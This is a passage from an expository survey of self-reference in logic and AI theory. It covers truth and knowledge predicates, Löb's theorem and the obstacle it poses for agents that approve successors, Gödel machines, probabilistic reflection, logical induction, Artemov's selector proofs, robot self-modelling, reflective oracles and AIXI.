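To form A*, we first move every "not" in A as far inward as it will go, then replace each ¬True("B") with True("¬B"). For most sentences this makes no difference. For "'1 = 2' is not true", the rule leads to True("¬(1 = 2)") and then to ¬(1 = 2), as it should. Perlis proved that adding this rule to a consistent first-order theory never makes it inconsistent.

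The Liar sentence is the exception. Let M be equivalent to ¬True("M"). By the new rule, True("M") is equivalent to True("¬M"). In the theory, a sentence and its negation are never both True, so neither M nor ¬M is True. Since M is equivalent to the claim that M is not True, the theory proves both M and that claim. Perlis thought this inconvenience would be as rare as such sentences are in ordinary conversation. He also preferred it to Saul Kripke's theory, in which the Liar is neither true nor false and the language itself cannot express that.

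*Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (Perlis, 1986) claims that knowledge and belief can be treated consistently as predicates despite Montague's result. If knowing a sentence requires it to be True in Perlis's sense, the reasoner can prove M but cannot know it, so Necessitation fails. This is a small loss if sentences like M are the only exceptions, but it is awkward for a reasoner that is supposed to report what it has established.

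#### A separate truth predicate

Gorbow's theory has one knowledge predicate, K, and one truth predicate, T, for all sentences, including those that contain K and T. It expresses the principle that knowledge requires truth as a single statement about all of them:

for every sentence x, K(x) → T(x)

The theory lets us infer T(⌜A⌝) from a proof of A, and A from a proof of T(⌜A⌝). It does not contain T(⌜A⌝) → A for every A, since that would bring back Montague's contradiction with T in place of K. So we can derive T(⌜D⌝) from K(⌜D⌝), but we can't then derive D.

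Necessitation holds without restriction in this theory, so if the theory proved D, it would also prove K(⌜D⌝), which is equivalent to ¬D. If it proved ¬D, it would also prove K(⌜D⌝), then T(⌜D⌝), and then D. Gorbow shows that the theory is consistent, so it can prove neither D nor ¬D, and the reasoner leaves open whether it knows D.

This solution keeps most of what makes predicates useful. It can even use self-reference to define *common knowledge*, which a group has when all its members know something and know that it is common knowledge. But the consistency proof is not fully reassuring, because it rests on models that use the ordinary numbers, and each of these satisfies only a finite part of the underlying truth theory. The reasoner also loses the most natural use of knowledge, which is to infer A directly from "I know that A", for any A.

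#### Unknown truthfulness

Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, keep the step from K(A) to A but deny that the reasoner knows it is always safe. Their theory contains Truth, the schema K(A) → A for every A, but not K(K(A) → A). They treat K as an operator and add the Knower sentence as a premise. The theory can prove that the Knower sentence is false, but only by using Truth. Since the reasoner doesn't know Truth, the proof doesn't show that the reasoner knows the conclusion.

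Alexander had already made this work for a predicate together with full arithmetic. He divided the axioms into those the reasoner knows and those that are true but that it may not know, and limited Necessitation to proofs that use only the first kind. Truth is an axiom of the second kind. To show that the result is consistent, he read K(⌜A⌝) as "A follows from the axioms the reasoner knows". Those axioms are true on this reading, so everything that follows from them is true, which means Truth holds.

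Alexander and Pedersen worried that a consistency proof might succeed only because someone had left out an important principle about knowledge. They therefore proved that the Knower leads to no contradiction when combined with any background principles that remain true however much the reasoner learns. Slightly weakening this requirement extends the result to the principle that a reasoner that knows A knows that it knows A. Their approach has to give up the usual possible-worlds semantics for knowledge, due to Kripke, because unrestricted Necessitation always holds there.

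On this account, an observer can prove D but the reasoner can't know it. Whether that is acceptable depends on who needs the theory. An engineer who describes a robot from outside can use Truth. But suppose the robot finds a note in its memory that it once knew the truck's brakes were sound, with no record of the evidence. The engineer can infer that the brakes were sound, but the robot may be unable to, even if it knows the note is accurate, because it doesn't know that what it knows is true.

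## Whether a reasoner can trust its own proofs

A robot that has lost the evidence for an old belief can't recheck it. Proofs seem safer, because anyone can recheck them line by line. But a program may also rely on a proof that nobody has written out, because it has good reason to think one exists.

A system called FOL (after "first-order logic") made practical use of this idea. Weyhrauch presented it in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978) to show how a computer could use logicians' traditional ideas, at a time when formal systems were out of favour in artificial intelligence. FOL can work with an *object theory* about some subject, such as crates, and a *metatheory* about the object theory's sentences and proofs. The metatheory has names for those sentences and a predicate Prov(x), meaning "the sentence x has a proof".

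Suppose the object theory contains a thousand sentences of the form "If crate 1 is late, crate 2 is late", "If crate 2 is late, crate 3 is late" and so on. An ordinary proof that crate 1,001 will be late if crate 1 is takes about a thousand steps. In the metatheory, a user can prove once and for all that any such chain, whatever its length, yields a provable conditional from its first item to its last. Applied to the crates, this gives

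Prov(⌜if crate 1 is late, crate 1,001 is late⌝)

The user can then add the sentence itself to the object theory as a theorem. The metatheory mentions the sentence and the object theory uses it, so this step moves from a name to the thing named, as the down arrow does in 2-Lisp.

If the metatheory is right, an ordinary proof exists and the step only saves work. If the metatheory has a false axiom, for example that whenever a conditional is provable its converse is too, the step can add false statements about crates to the object theory. John Harrison's survey *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* questions whether theorem provers need such principles in practice. A programmer could instead write a routine that generates the thousand-step proof on demand, so the result depends only on the original rules.

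An engineer can justify the step by arguing, from outside the system, that the metatheory describes the object theory correctly. It would be more convenient if the system could make this argument itself, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits what the system can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a system that includes *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T can then serve as its own metatheory, with Gödel numbers as the names of its sentences. We write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

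- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can check any particular proof by calculation.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ takes one more step.
- **Iteration:** T proves □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the argument for Necessitation itself.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence L that amounts to "If I have a proof, then φ".

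1. □φ → φ, by assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), by applying Necessitation to one half of line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by Distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by Distribution again.
6. □L → □□L, by Iteration.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. L, from lines 8 and 2.
10. □L, by applying Necessitation to line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

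The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Without it, T can still prove that □L implies □φ, but cannot get from □φ to φ.

The *soundness schema* for T is the set of all sentences □φ → φ. If T proved every sentence in the schema, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove the whole schema. It proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it can prove anyway.

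Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T has no proof of 0 = 1", which logicians write as Con(T), for "T is consistent". If T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

Moore's autoepistemic reasoner, by contrast, can accept LP → P for every P, since it believes ¬LP whenever it doesn't believe P. A consistent T can't get □φ → φ in the same way, because it can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in T. An inconsistent system proves everything, so "T has no proof of φ" implies that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

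The two settings also differ on self-supporting claims. Given only the premise LP → P, Moore's reasoner may either believe P or not. But if a sentence H is equivalent in T to its own provability (H ↔ □H), then T proves □H → H and therefore, by Löb's theorem, H.

FOL's step is weaker than the soundness schema because it gives φ only once □φ has been proved. Suppose we add it to T as a rule: from a proof of □φ, infer φ. If T is right whenever it proves that a proof exists, the rule gives no new theorems, because each φ already has an ordinary proof. The soundness schema always gives new ones, including Con(T). But the rule can make a consistent theory inconsistent. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA has a proof of 0 = 1" keeps it consistent. The extended theory proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1 itself, so the rule would let it infer 0 = 1.

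### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem matters for an agent that wants to replace itself with a better one. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* defines *tiling* as a repeating pattern in which an agent creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. A 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, describes the difficulty the theorem creates for such agents.

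Consider a cautious warehouse robot that acts only after proving in T that its action is safe. Its owners offer it a faster controller that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Let S(b) be the sentence "If the new controller does b, nobody gets hurt". The robot might reason about any action b as follows:

1. The new controller does b only if it has proved S(b) in T. This follows from its program.
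2. So if it does b, then □S(b).
3. So if it does b, S(b) is true and nobody gets hurt.

The move from line 2 to line 3 needs □S(b) → S(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves S(b). The robot would therefore have to prove S(b) in advance for each action the new controller might take, but the point of a faster controller was to find proofs the old one had not found.

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write a soundness axiom that covers the whole system, including the axiom itself. Adding this axiom would make the system inconsistent, because the system would then prove its own soundness schema.

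We could instead give the robot a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with the soundness schema for T₀ added, let T₂ be T₁ with the schema for T₁ added, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The robot with T₀ can't approve another successor by this argument. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objects that the agents' mathematical strength drops with each replacement, when the aim was for each agent to trust as much mathematics as the last.

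Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the sequence. A theory that contains every Tₙ can prove the soundness of each of them, so a robot that uses it can choose a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. But it must choose a particular number, and each later successor must use a lower one. The number of upgrades the agents can make therefore depends on that choice, even if all the upgrades are equally safe.

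Some proof-based agents can nevertheless tile. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that Soares and Benja Fallenstein had shown this for environments about which the agent can prove certain convenient properties, and extends the result to causal graphs with a specific structure. Abram Demski's later *Understanding Trust* warns against looking for one good property that each agent will pass on in isolation from the others. For example, an argument that an agent will preserve its goals also relies on how the agent reasons and chooses, so those features have to persist too.

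Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that demand proof and want a general guarantee before they hand over control. People routinely replace machines and hire successors without such proof. An agent that accepts strong evidence instead avoids the obstacle, but it then needs some other account of how much to trust a reasoner like itself.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, described in *Gödel Machines*, requires a proof before each rewrite. According to his *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about its environment and the goal its users have given it. A *proof searcher* generates programs paired with proofs. When it finds a proof that running the paired program would improve the machine's expected success, the machine runs that program, which rewrites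 the machine's code. The rewrite can change any part of the code and may destroy the proof searcher itself.

It isn't enough to prove that the new code is better than the old code would be if the machine never changed again. The old code includes a proof searcher that might find something better tomorrow. The machine has to prove

expected utility if it rewrites itself now > expected utility if it keeps searching

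*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), also by Schmidhuber, concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because before rewriting itself it must prove that looking for alternatives is not worthwhile.

Whether Löb's theorem is an obstacle depends on where a rewrite's benefit comes from. If a rewrite makes a robot's steering more accurate and leaves the proof searcher alone, the machine may be able to prove the benefit from facts about steering. But if a rewrite makes the proof searcher twice as fast, most of the benefit comes from later rewrites that nobody has thought of yet. Even given that it will make each of these only after proving it useful, the machine needs the soundness schema for its own axioms to conclude that they will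 be useful. This puts it in the same position as the warehouse robot.

The optimality theorem is consistent with this, since it covers only rewrites whose usefulness the machine can prove. Schmidhuber makes a stronger claim, that if the machine can't find a provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. But an engineer who trusts the machine's axioms can add their soundness schema as a premise, and may then be able to prove that the faster searcher is an improvement.

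*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. Its coding agents modify their own code, and an archive keeps successful versions as starting points for further changes. The rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which versions to modify next stay fixed, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can also edit their procedure for modifying themselves.

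### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a reasoner that could hold its beliefs as probabilities and have accurate beliefs about them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth.

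P(φ) is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence φ. The reasoner's language has a symbol, Prob, for its own probabilities, so it can form sentences such as Prob(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3. P must be *coherent*, meaning that there is a probability distribution over the possible interpretations of the language such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total probability of the interpretations in which φ is true. Contradictions therefore get probability 0, and logical truths get 1.

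A reasoner cannot have perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. Suppose it is certain of the exact value of each one, and let G be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that G is false, so P(G) should be 0. If P(G) is less than 1, it is certain that G is true, so P(G) should be 1.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore required certainty only about open intervals. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

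if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

If P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < p, or "My probability for this sentence is below p", where p is a rational number between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose P(G) < p. By the scheme, the reasoner is certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) < p. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
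2. Suppose P(G) > p. The reasoner is then certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) > p, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0. That is not above p.
3. So P(G) = p.

Assigning the sentence probability p causes no contradiction, because every open interval around p contains numbers on both sides of it. In Yudkowsky's example, where p is 30 per cent, the reasoner is certain that its probability for the sentence is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. It assigns a 30 per cent chance to that probability being slightly below 0.3, and it assigns the same 30 per cent to the sentence.

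The same reasoning with p = 1 shows a drawback of the compromise. P(G) must now be 1, so the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is below 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, but the reasoner is still completely certain of something false about itself. The scheme guarantees accuracy about intervals, but not that everything the reasoner is certain of is true.

#### Why such a reasoner exists

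One sentence is easy to handle, but P has to satisfy the scheme for all sentences at once. The existence proof uses *Kakutani's fixed-point theorem*, which concerns a function f that assigns a set of points, instead of a single point, to each point x. Suppose that:

- X is a non-empty set in ordinary finite-dimensional space that is closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points;
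- for every x in X, f(x) is a non-empty convex subset of X;
- f has a *closed graph*: if points x₁, x₂, … approach x, points y₁, y₂, … approach y, and each yₙ is in f(xₙ), then y is in f(x).

Then some point x is a member of f(x).

The 30 per cent sentence is a one-dimensional example. Let x be the probability the reasoner actually assigns to the sentence, and let f(x) be the set of probabilities it could assign if it described x as the scheme requires.

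| Actual probability x | What the reasoner is certain of | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | The value is below 0.3 | only 1 |
| exactly 0.3 | The value is as close to 0.3 as anyone asks | every number from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | The value is above 0.3 | only 0 |

The only x that belongs to its own set is 0.3, where the set contains every value from 0 to 1. A function that jumped straight from 1 to 0 at 0.3 would have no fixed point.

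For the general result, each point is a complete assignment of probabilities to sentences. The space therefore has infinitely many dimensions, so the proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for such spaces. X is the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms of a chosen theory. For each assignment P, f(P) contains every assignment in X that gives probability 1 to all true statements about P of the form a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b. A fixed point gives probability 1 to all such true statements about itself, as the scheme requires.

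The closed graph requires the strict inequalities. If a sequence of assignments approaches P and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then φ's probability under the later assignments also lies between them, so the required certainty carries over to the limit. With ≤ in place of <, P(φ) could equal a even though every assignment in the sequence gave φ a probability slightly below a, and the certainty might not carry over.

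A reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that the theorem as first stated was trivial because it covered only sentences without Prob. A reasoner could satisfy it by giving every sentence probability 0 or 1. The authors replied that their proof already covered the full language, and they corrected the statement. The result doesn't give a method for computing P, and Yudkowsky wrote that it did not yet resolve the obstacle for successors.

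The scheme above is an *outer* principle, which theorists state about P from outside. An *inner* principle is one that the reasoner itself believes about Prob. A later Alignment Forum post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that a reasoner satisfying the outer principle cannot assign positive probability to both Prob's coherence and an inner principle. A reasoner can therefore satisfy the scheme without being able to endorse it as a general truth about itself, which is the kind of self-endorsement a successor would need.

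### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. On day n it assigns the sentence φ the probability Pₙ(φ), while an ordinary deductive process gradually lists the theorems of some theory.

We can think of Pₙ(φ) as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if φ is true. The algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it regularly charged 20 cents for tickets that it expected to price at 80 cents the next day, a trader could keep buying them and selling them a day later. Its prices therefore have to account for predictable price changes in advance.

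Ordinary probability has the same feature. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of finding a fingerprint. If she finds it, she will be 80 per cent sure that Miss Scarlet is guilty, and otherwise 30 per cent sure. Her probability now should be

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

A logical inductor comes to satisfy a similar condition for what it will learn from more computation. Its current probability for a sentence approaches its current expectation of the probability it will assign later.

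The *self-trust* theorem adds that it defers to its later opinions. Let f(n) be a day after n, and let p be a probability such as 0.8. Roughly speaking:

Pₙ(φ, supposing that P_f(n)(φ) > p) is at least about p

The inductor's current probability for φ is at least about 80 per cent, conditional on its probability for φ being above 80 per cent after further computation.

Stated with a sharp cutoff, this would be false. Let φ be equivalent to "On day f(n), my probability for φ will be no higher than 0.5". If the inductor supposes that the later probability is above 0.5, then φ is false on that supposition and should get probability 0. The theorem avoids the problem with a weight I that rises gradually from 0 to 1. For p = 0.8 and a margin of 0.01, I is 0 if the later probability is 0.8 or less, one half if it is 0.805, and 1 if it is 0.81 or more. Writing Eₙ for the inductor's expected value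 on day n, and counting φ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem says

Eₙ(φ × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I)

where ≳ means "greater than or equal to, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Like the probabilistic reflection scheme, it allows only limited precision about one's own probabilities.

The theorem concerns confidence and, unlike the soundness schema, doesn't require the later belief to be true, so a sentence given 80 per cent may well turn out false. People proved the theorem about the inductor from outside. The inductor's prices conform to it more and more closely, but the inductor doesn't have to prove it as a general law to benefit from it.

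*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts inductors with deductive systems. A deductive system that proves "If I prove φ at some point, then φ is true" becomes inconsistent when φ is a contradiction, whereas inductors trust their deductive process in a weaker, finitary sense. For example, an inductor for PA comes to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, and likewise for 2ⁿ symbols or any other computable bound. It never becomes certain of Con(PA), the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length.

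This is a good model of how a reasoner can rely on its own future thinking, but its guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorem doesn't specify the day by which the error will be small, so an agent that must decide on a successor now can't tell whether the error is small yet. The agent would also need to trust its successor's actions, not just its probabilities.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

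The logician Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. He argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency in the way that David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central goal of logic in the 1920s, understood it. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D: "D is free of contradictions". A *selector proof* of the series has two parts:

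- an operation t that takes any D and produces a proof that D is free of contradictions;
- a proof that t works for every D.

Artemov gives such a proof for PA and formalises it in PA. His earlier paper *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) argues that the formula Con(PA) had "distorted the original notion of consistency". The disagreement is easiest to see with the two formulas side by side:

| Formula | Can PA prove it? |
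|---|---|
| For every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1 | No, if PA is consistent |
| For every x, t(x) is a proof in PA of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" | Yes |

We can get from the lower formula to the upper one only by assuming that what PA proves about each x is true. PA can't prove that assumption in general, so Artemov's result is compatible with Gödel's theorem and Löb's. The dispute is over whether the lower formula, together with the operation t, counts as a proof of consistency.

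One objection is that a selector proof can be too easy to give. If x is not a proof of 0 = 1, let t write out the calculation that shows this. If x is a proof of 0 = 1, let t extend it to a proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1", which is possible because anything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that t works in both cases, but the argument would be just as valid if PA were inconsistent, so it gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent.

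Artemov's own selector is better than this because it explains why each derivation is safe. Any derivation D contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit, and PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. The selector uses the definition for the right level to show that every line of D is true, and therefore that D doesn't end in 0 = 1. A sceptic about PA could object that this explanation uses PA.

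Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, reports an observation by Kurahashi and Sinclaire that sets an upper limit on Artemov's programme, and connects selector proofs with *relative consistency*, the claim that one theory is consistent if another is. Suppose PA has a selector proof of the consistency of another theory, U, but U is inconsistent. Then some x is a proof of 0 = 1 in U. PA can prove this by calculation, but the selector also produces a PA proof that x is not such a proof, so PA is inconsistent too. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that U is consistent if PA is.

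This rules out a selector proof in PA for PA + Con(PA), since that theory would then prove its own consistency in Gödel's sense. Gadsby shows that PA still has selector proofs for infinitely many of its true extensions. He adds a caveat about whether the selectors from his method are "contentual" in Artemov's sense. The term comes from Hilbert and describes reasoning that takes account of what the signs mean.

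*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that mathematicians already use selector proofs informally throughout the study of formal systems. It also states that accepting them adds no new theorems to PA. They change what counts as proving a series of statements.

For an agent, the useful part of Artemov's distinction is the difference between having a particular proof and knowing only that some proof exists. For any particular D and φ, PA proves "If D is a proof of φ, then φ". If D is a proof of φ, PA proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it isn't, PA can verify that by calculation, and the conditional again follows. Löb's theorem applies only when the agent has to rely on a proof it hasn't seen. The warehouse robot could let the new controller search for proofs, as long as the controller sends each one back for checking before it acts. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding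 one, so the robot would still benefit from the new controller, but it could never hand over control completely.

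## Agents that model themselves when they act

An agent can use a model of its body to predict what a motor command will do, and robots were learning such models by 2006. An agent can also try to predict which command it will send. This is harder, because knowing the prediction may change the agent's choice.

### Learning the shape of one's own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started without knowing how its parts fitted together. Its program repeated three steps:

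1. Perform an action, at first a random one, and record how the body tilts.
2. Build 15 candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. Search for the action on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, and perform it next.

After 16 actions, the program used the most accurate model to find a way of walking in simulation. The real robot then moved forward too, though not exactly as the simulation predicted. When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, detected the shorter leg and developed a new gait. At that stage the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, not their arrangement.

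In 30 runs of each version, programs that chose informative actions inferred the correct arrangement more often than programs that acted at random, with the same number of actions and about the same amount of computing. The robot could not directly check its model, but disagreement among the candidate models gave it some indication of error. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.43, so disagreement was a useful but unreliable warning.

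A robot can also recover from damage by adjusting its movements directly, without first modelling what has happened to its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that this can work very well for a well-defined task, but often relies on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling needs more data but can handle much larger changes.

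A damaged robot may hurt itself further by trying unusual movements. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids this by having the robot keep its ordinary gait, designed for an intact body, while a motion sensor records the result. A program then searches for the damaged body whose simulated walk best matches the recording. This is safer than the 2006 method, but the program can't distinguish two kinds of damage that produce the same readings in that gait, whereas the 2006 robot chose its actions to tell such cases apart.

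Other robots learn from cameras. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a 12-joint legged robot that learned how its body moves from a single first-person camera, with no prior information about its shape. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blurred and noisy images made a robot worse at planning, recovering from damage and modelling its own shape. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from the background restored nearly all the lost performance.

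A robot that watches itself from outside must also know which body in the picture is its own. Perry had this problem when he mistook his reflection for another shopper. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a robot that solves it by looking for the body that moves in response to its commands. The robot can pick itself out from several bodies without labels, and then build a three-dimensional model for reaching and avoiding obstacles. Perry could have done the same test by waving. The test might fail in the warehouse if all fifty robots received the same command at once, so R7 would have to make a movement the others were not making.

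### An agent that does the opposite

A body model takes the motor command as an input and does not determine which command the robot will choose. The 2006 robot could therefore simulate many gaits that it never used. Its leg also stayed the same when its model of the leg was wrong. When an agent predicts its own choice, however, the prediction can influence what it chooses.

Suppose R7 has to pass a pillar on the left or the right. Its program predicts which way R7 will go and then sends it the other way, so no definite prediction can be correct.

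The same problem arises in ordinary games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each has the other's source code. If the first will choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that, it will choose tails as well. If each program tries to predict the other's choice by running it, neither will ever finish.

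Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that even a halting oracle would not help. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute, and a halting oracle answers whether any ordinary program will halt. A player with a halting oracle could predict an ordinary program, but not in general an opponent that also had one.

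### Reflective oracles

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about probabilities and sometimes answers at random. Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle, O, and that always halts with 0 or 1. A question to the oracle consists of M and a fraction p. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every such M and p:

- when M outputs 1 with probability above p, O(M, p) is always 1;
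- when M outputs 1 with probability below p, O(M, p) is always 0;
- when the probability is exactly p, O(M, p) may be either, chosen at random with any odds.

The contrary agent can now be a program C that asks about itself and does the opposite:

C = 1 − O(C, ½)

There are three possibilities for how often the oracle returns 1 when C asks this question.

| Chance that O returns 1 | Chance that C outputs 1 | What the definition requires |
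|---|---|---|
| below ½ | above ½ | O always returns 1 |
| exactly ½ | exactly ½ | nothing further |
| above ½ | below ½ | O always returns 0 |

The top and bottom rows each lead to a contradiction, so the oracle must return 1 exactly half the time, and C then outputs 1 half the time. The oracle's answers for other fractions are definite. For instance, O(C, 0.4) is always 1 and O(C, 0.6) is always 0, so another program can find C's probability of outputting 1 as precisely as it likes. It still can't predict what C will output on a particular run, because the oracle makes a new random choice each time.

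The oracle's probability of returning 1 depends on the question it is asked. If C instead returned 1 − O(C, 0.4), the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.6, and C would output 1 with probability 0.4. Similarly, a reasoner can consistently give a probability of exactly 30 per cent to the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 30 per cent". The proof that reflective oracles exist also uses Kakutani's theorem.

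An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose that action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and that the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2

This value is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Here it is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so O(E, ½) is 0. The agent performs the action the oracle returns, which is action 0, and gets $20.

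The same method works when the outcome depends on other agents that use the oracle. In matching pennies, each player's E refers to the other's program, which refers back to it. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads half the time. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

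The oracle therefore also determines which equilibrium the agents play. If two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, both keep left under one reflective oracle and both keep right under another. The theorem assumes that the drivers consult the same oracle and doesn't explain how they came to share it.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in. It gives more weight to environments that short programs can generate, rules out those that conflict with its observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

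AIXI can't include itself among these hypotheses. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so a world whose events depend on them is not a computable environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside the environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. By contrast, a warehouse robot is made of the same materials as the warehouse and may meet copies of itself.

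Adding hypotheses doesn't always solve the problem, because the agent's best strategy depends on which hypotheses it has. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Suppose a player considers only opponents that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The player's best strategy then has the same form. If the player also considers tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, its best strategy is no longer among those it considers. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategies for agents whose hypotheses come from that set.

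Their solution replaces computable environments with those that a program can generate by tossing coins and consulting a reflective oracle. A program of this type can also compute the weighted average of all these environments, and another can implement an agent that acts optimally given that average. The agent can therefore consider environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself. The oracle is not computable, but a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the answers of one such oracle. No one can tell from the guesses how close they are at any point.

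An agent can act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. For example, two such agents might play matching pennies without knowing the rules. If the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always chooses heads, the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first. But if it began with a strong belief that any change would mean no reward ever again, it would settle for winning a third of the time and never collect the evidence against that belief.

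Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. Each agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. The agents then explore enough to come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain that the 2016 paper did not correctly solve the original form of the problem, in which players know the game and do not use Thompson sampling. They also solve that case.

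#### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do afterwards. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions instead. It keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own *policy*, the rule that determines its action in each situation. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. It then uses that action as evidence about its policy.

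In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. Catt and his co-authors also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The proof requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among its hypotheses, and it assumes a technical condition that they consider plausible but have not proved.

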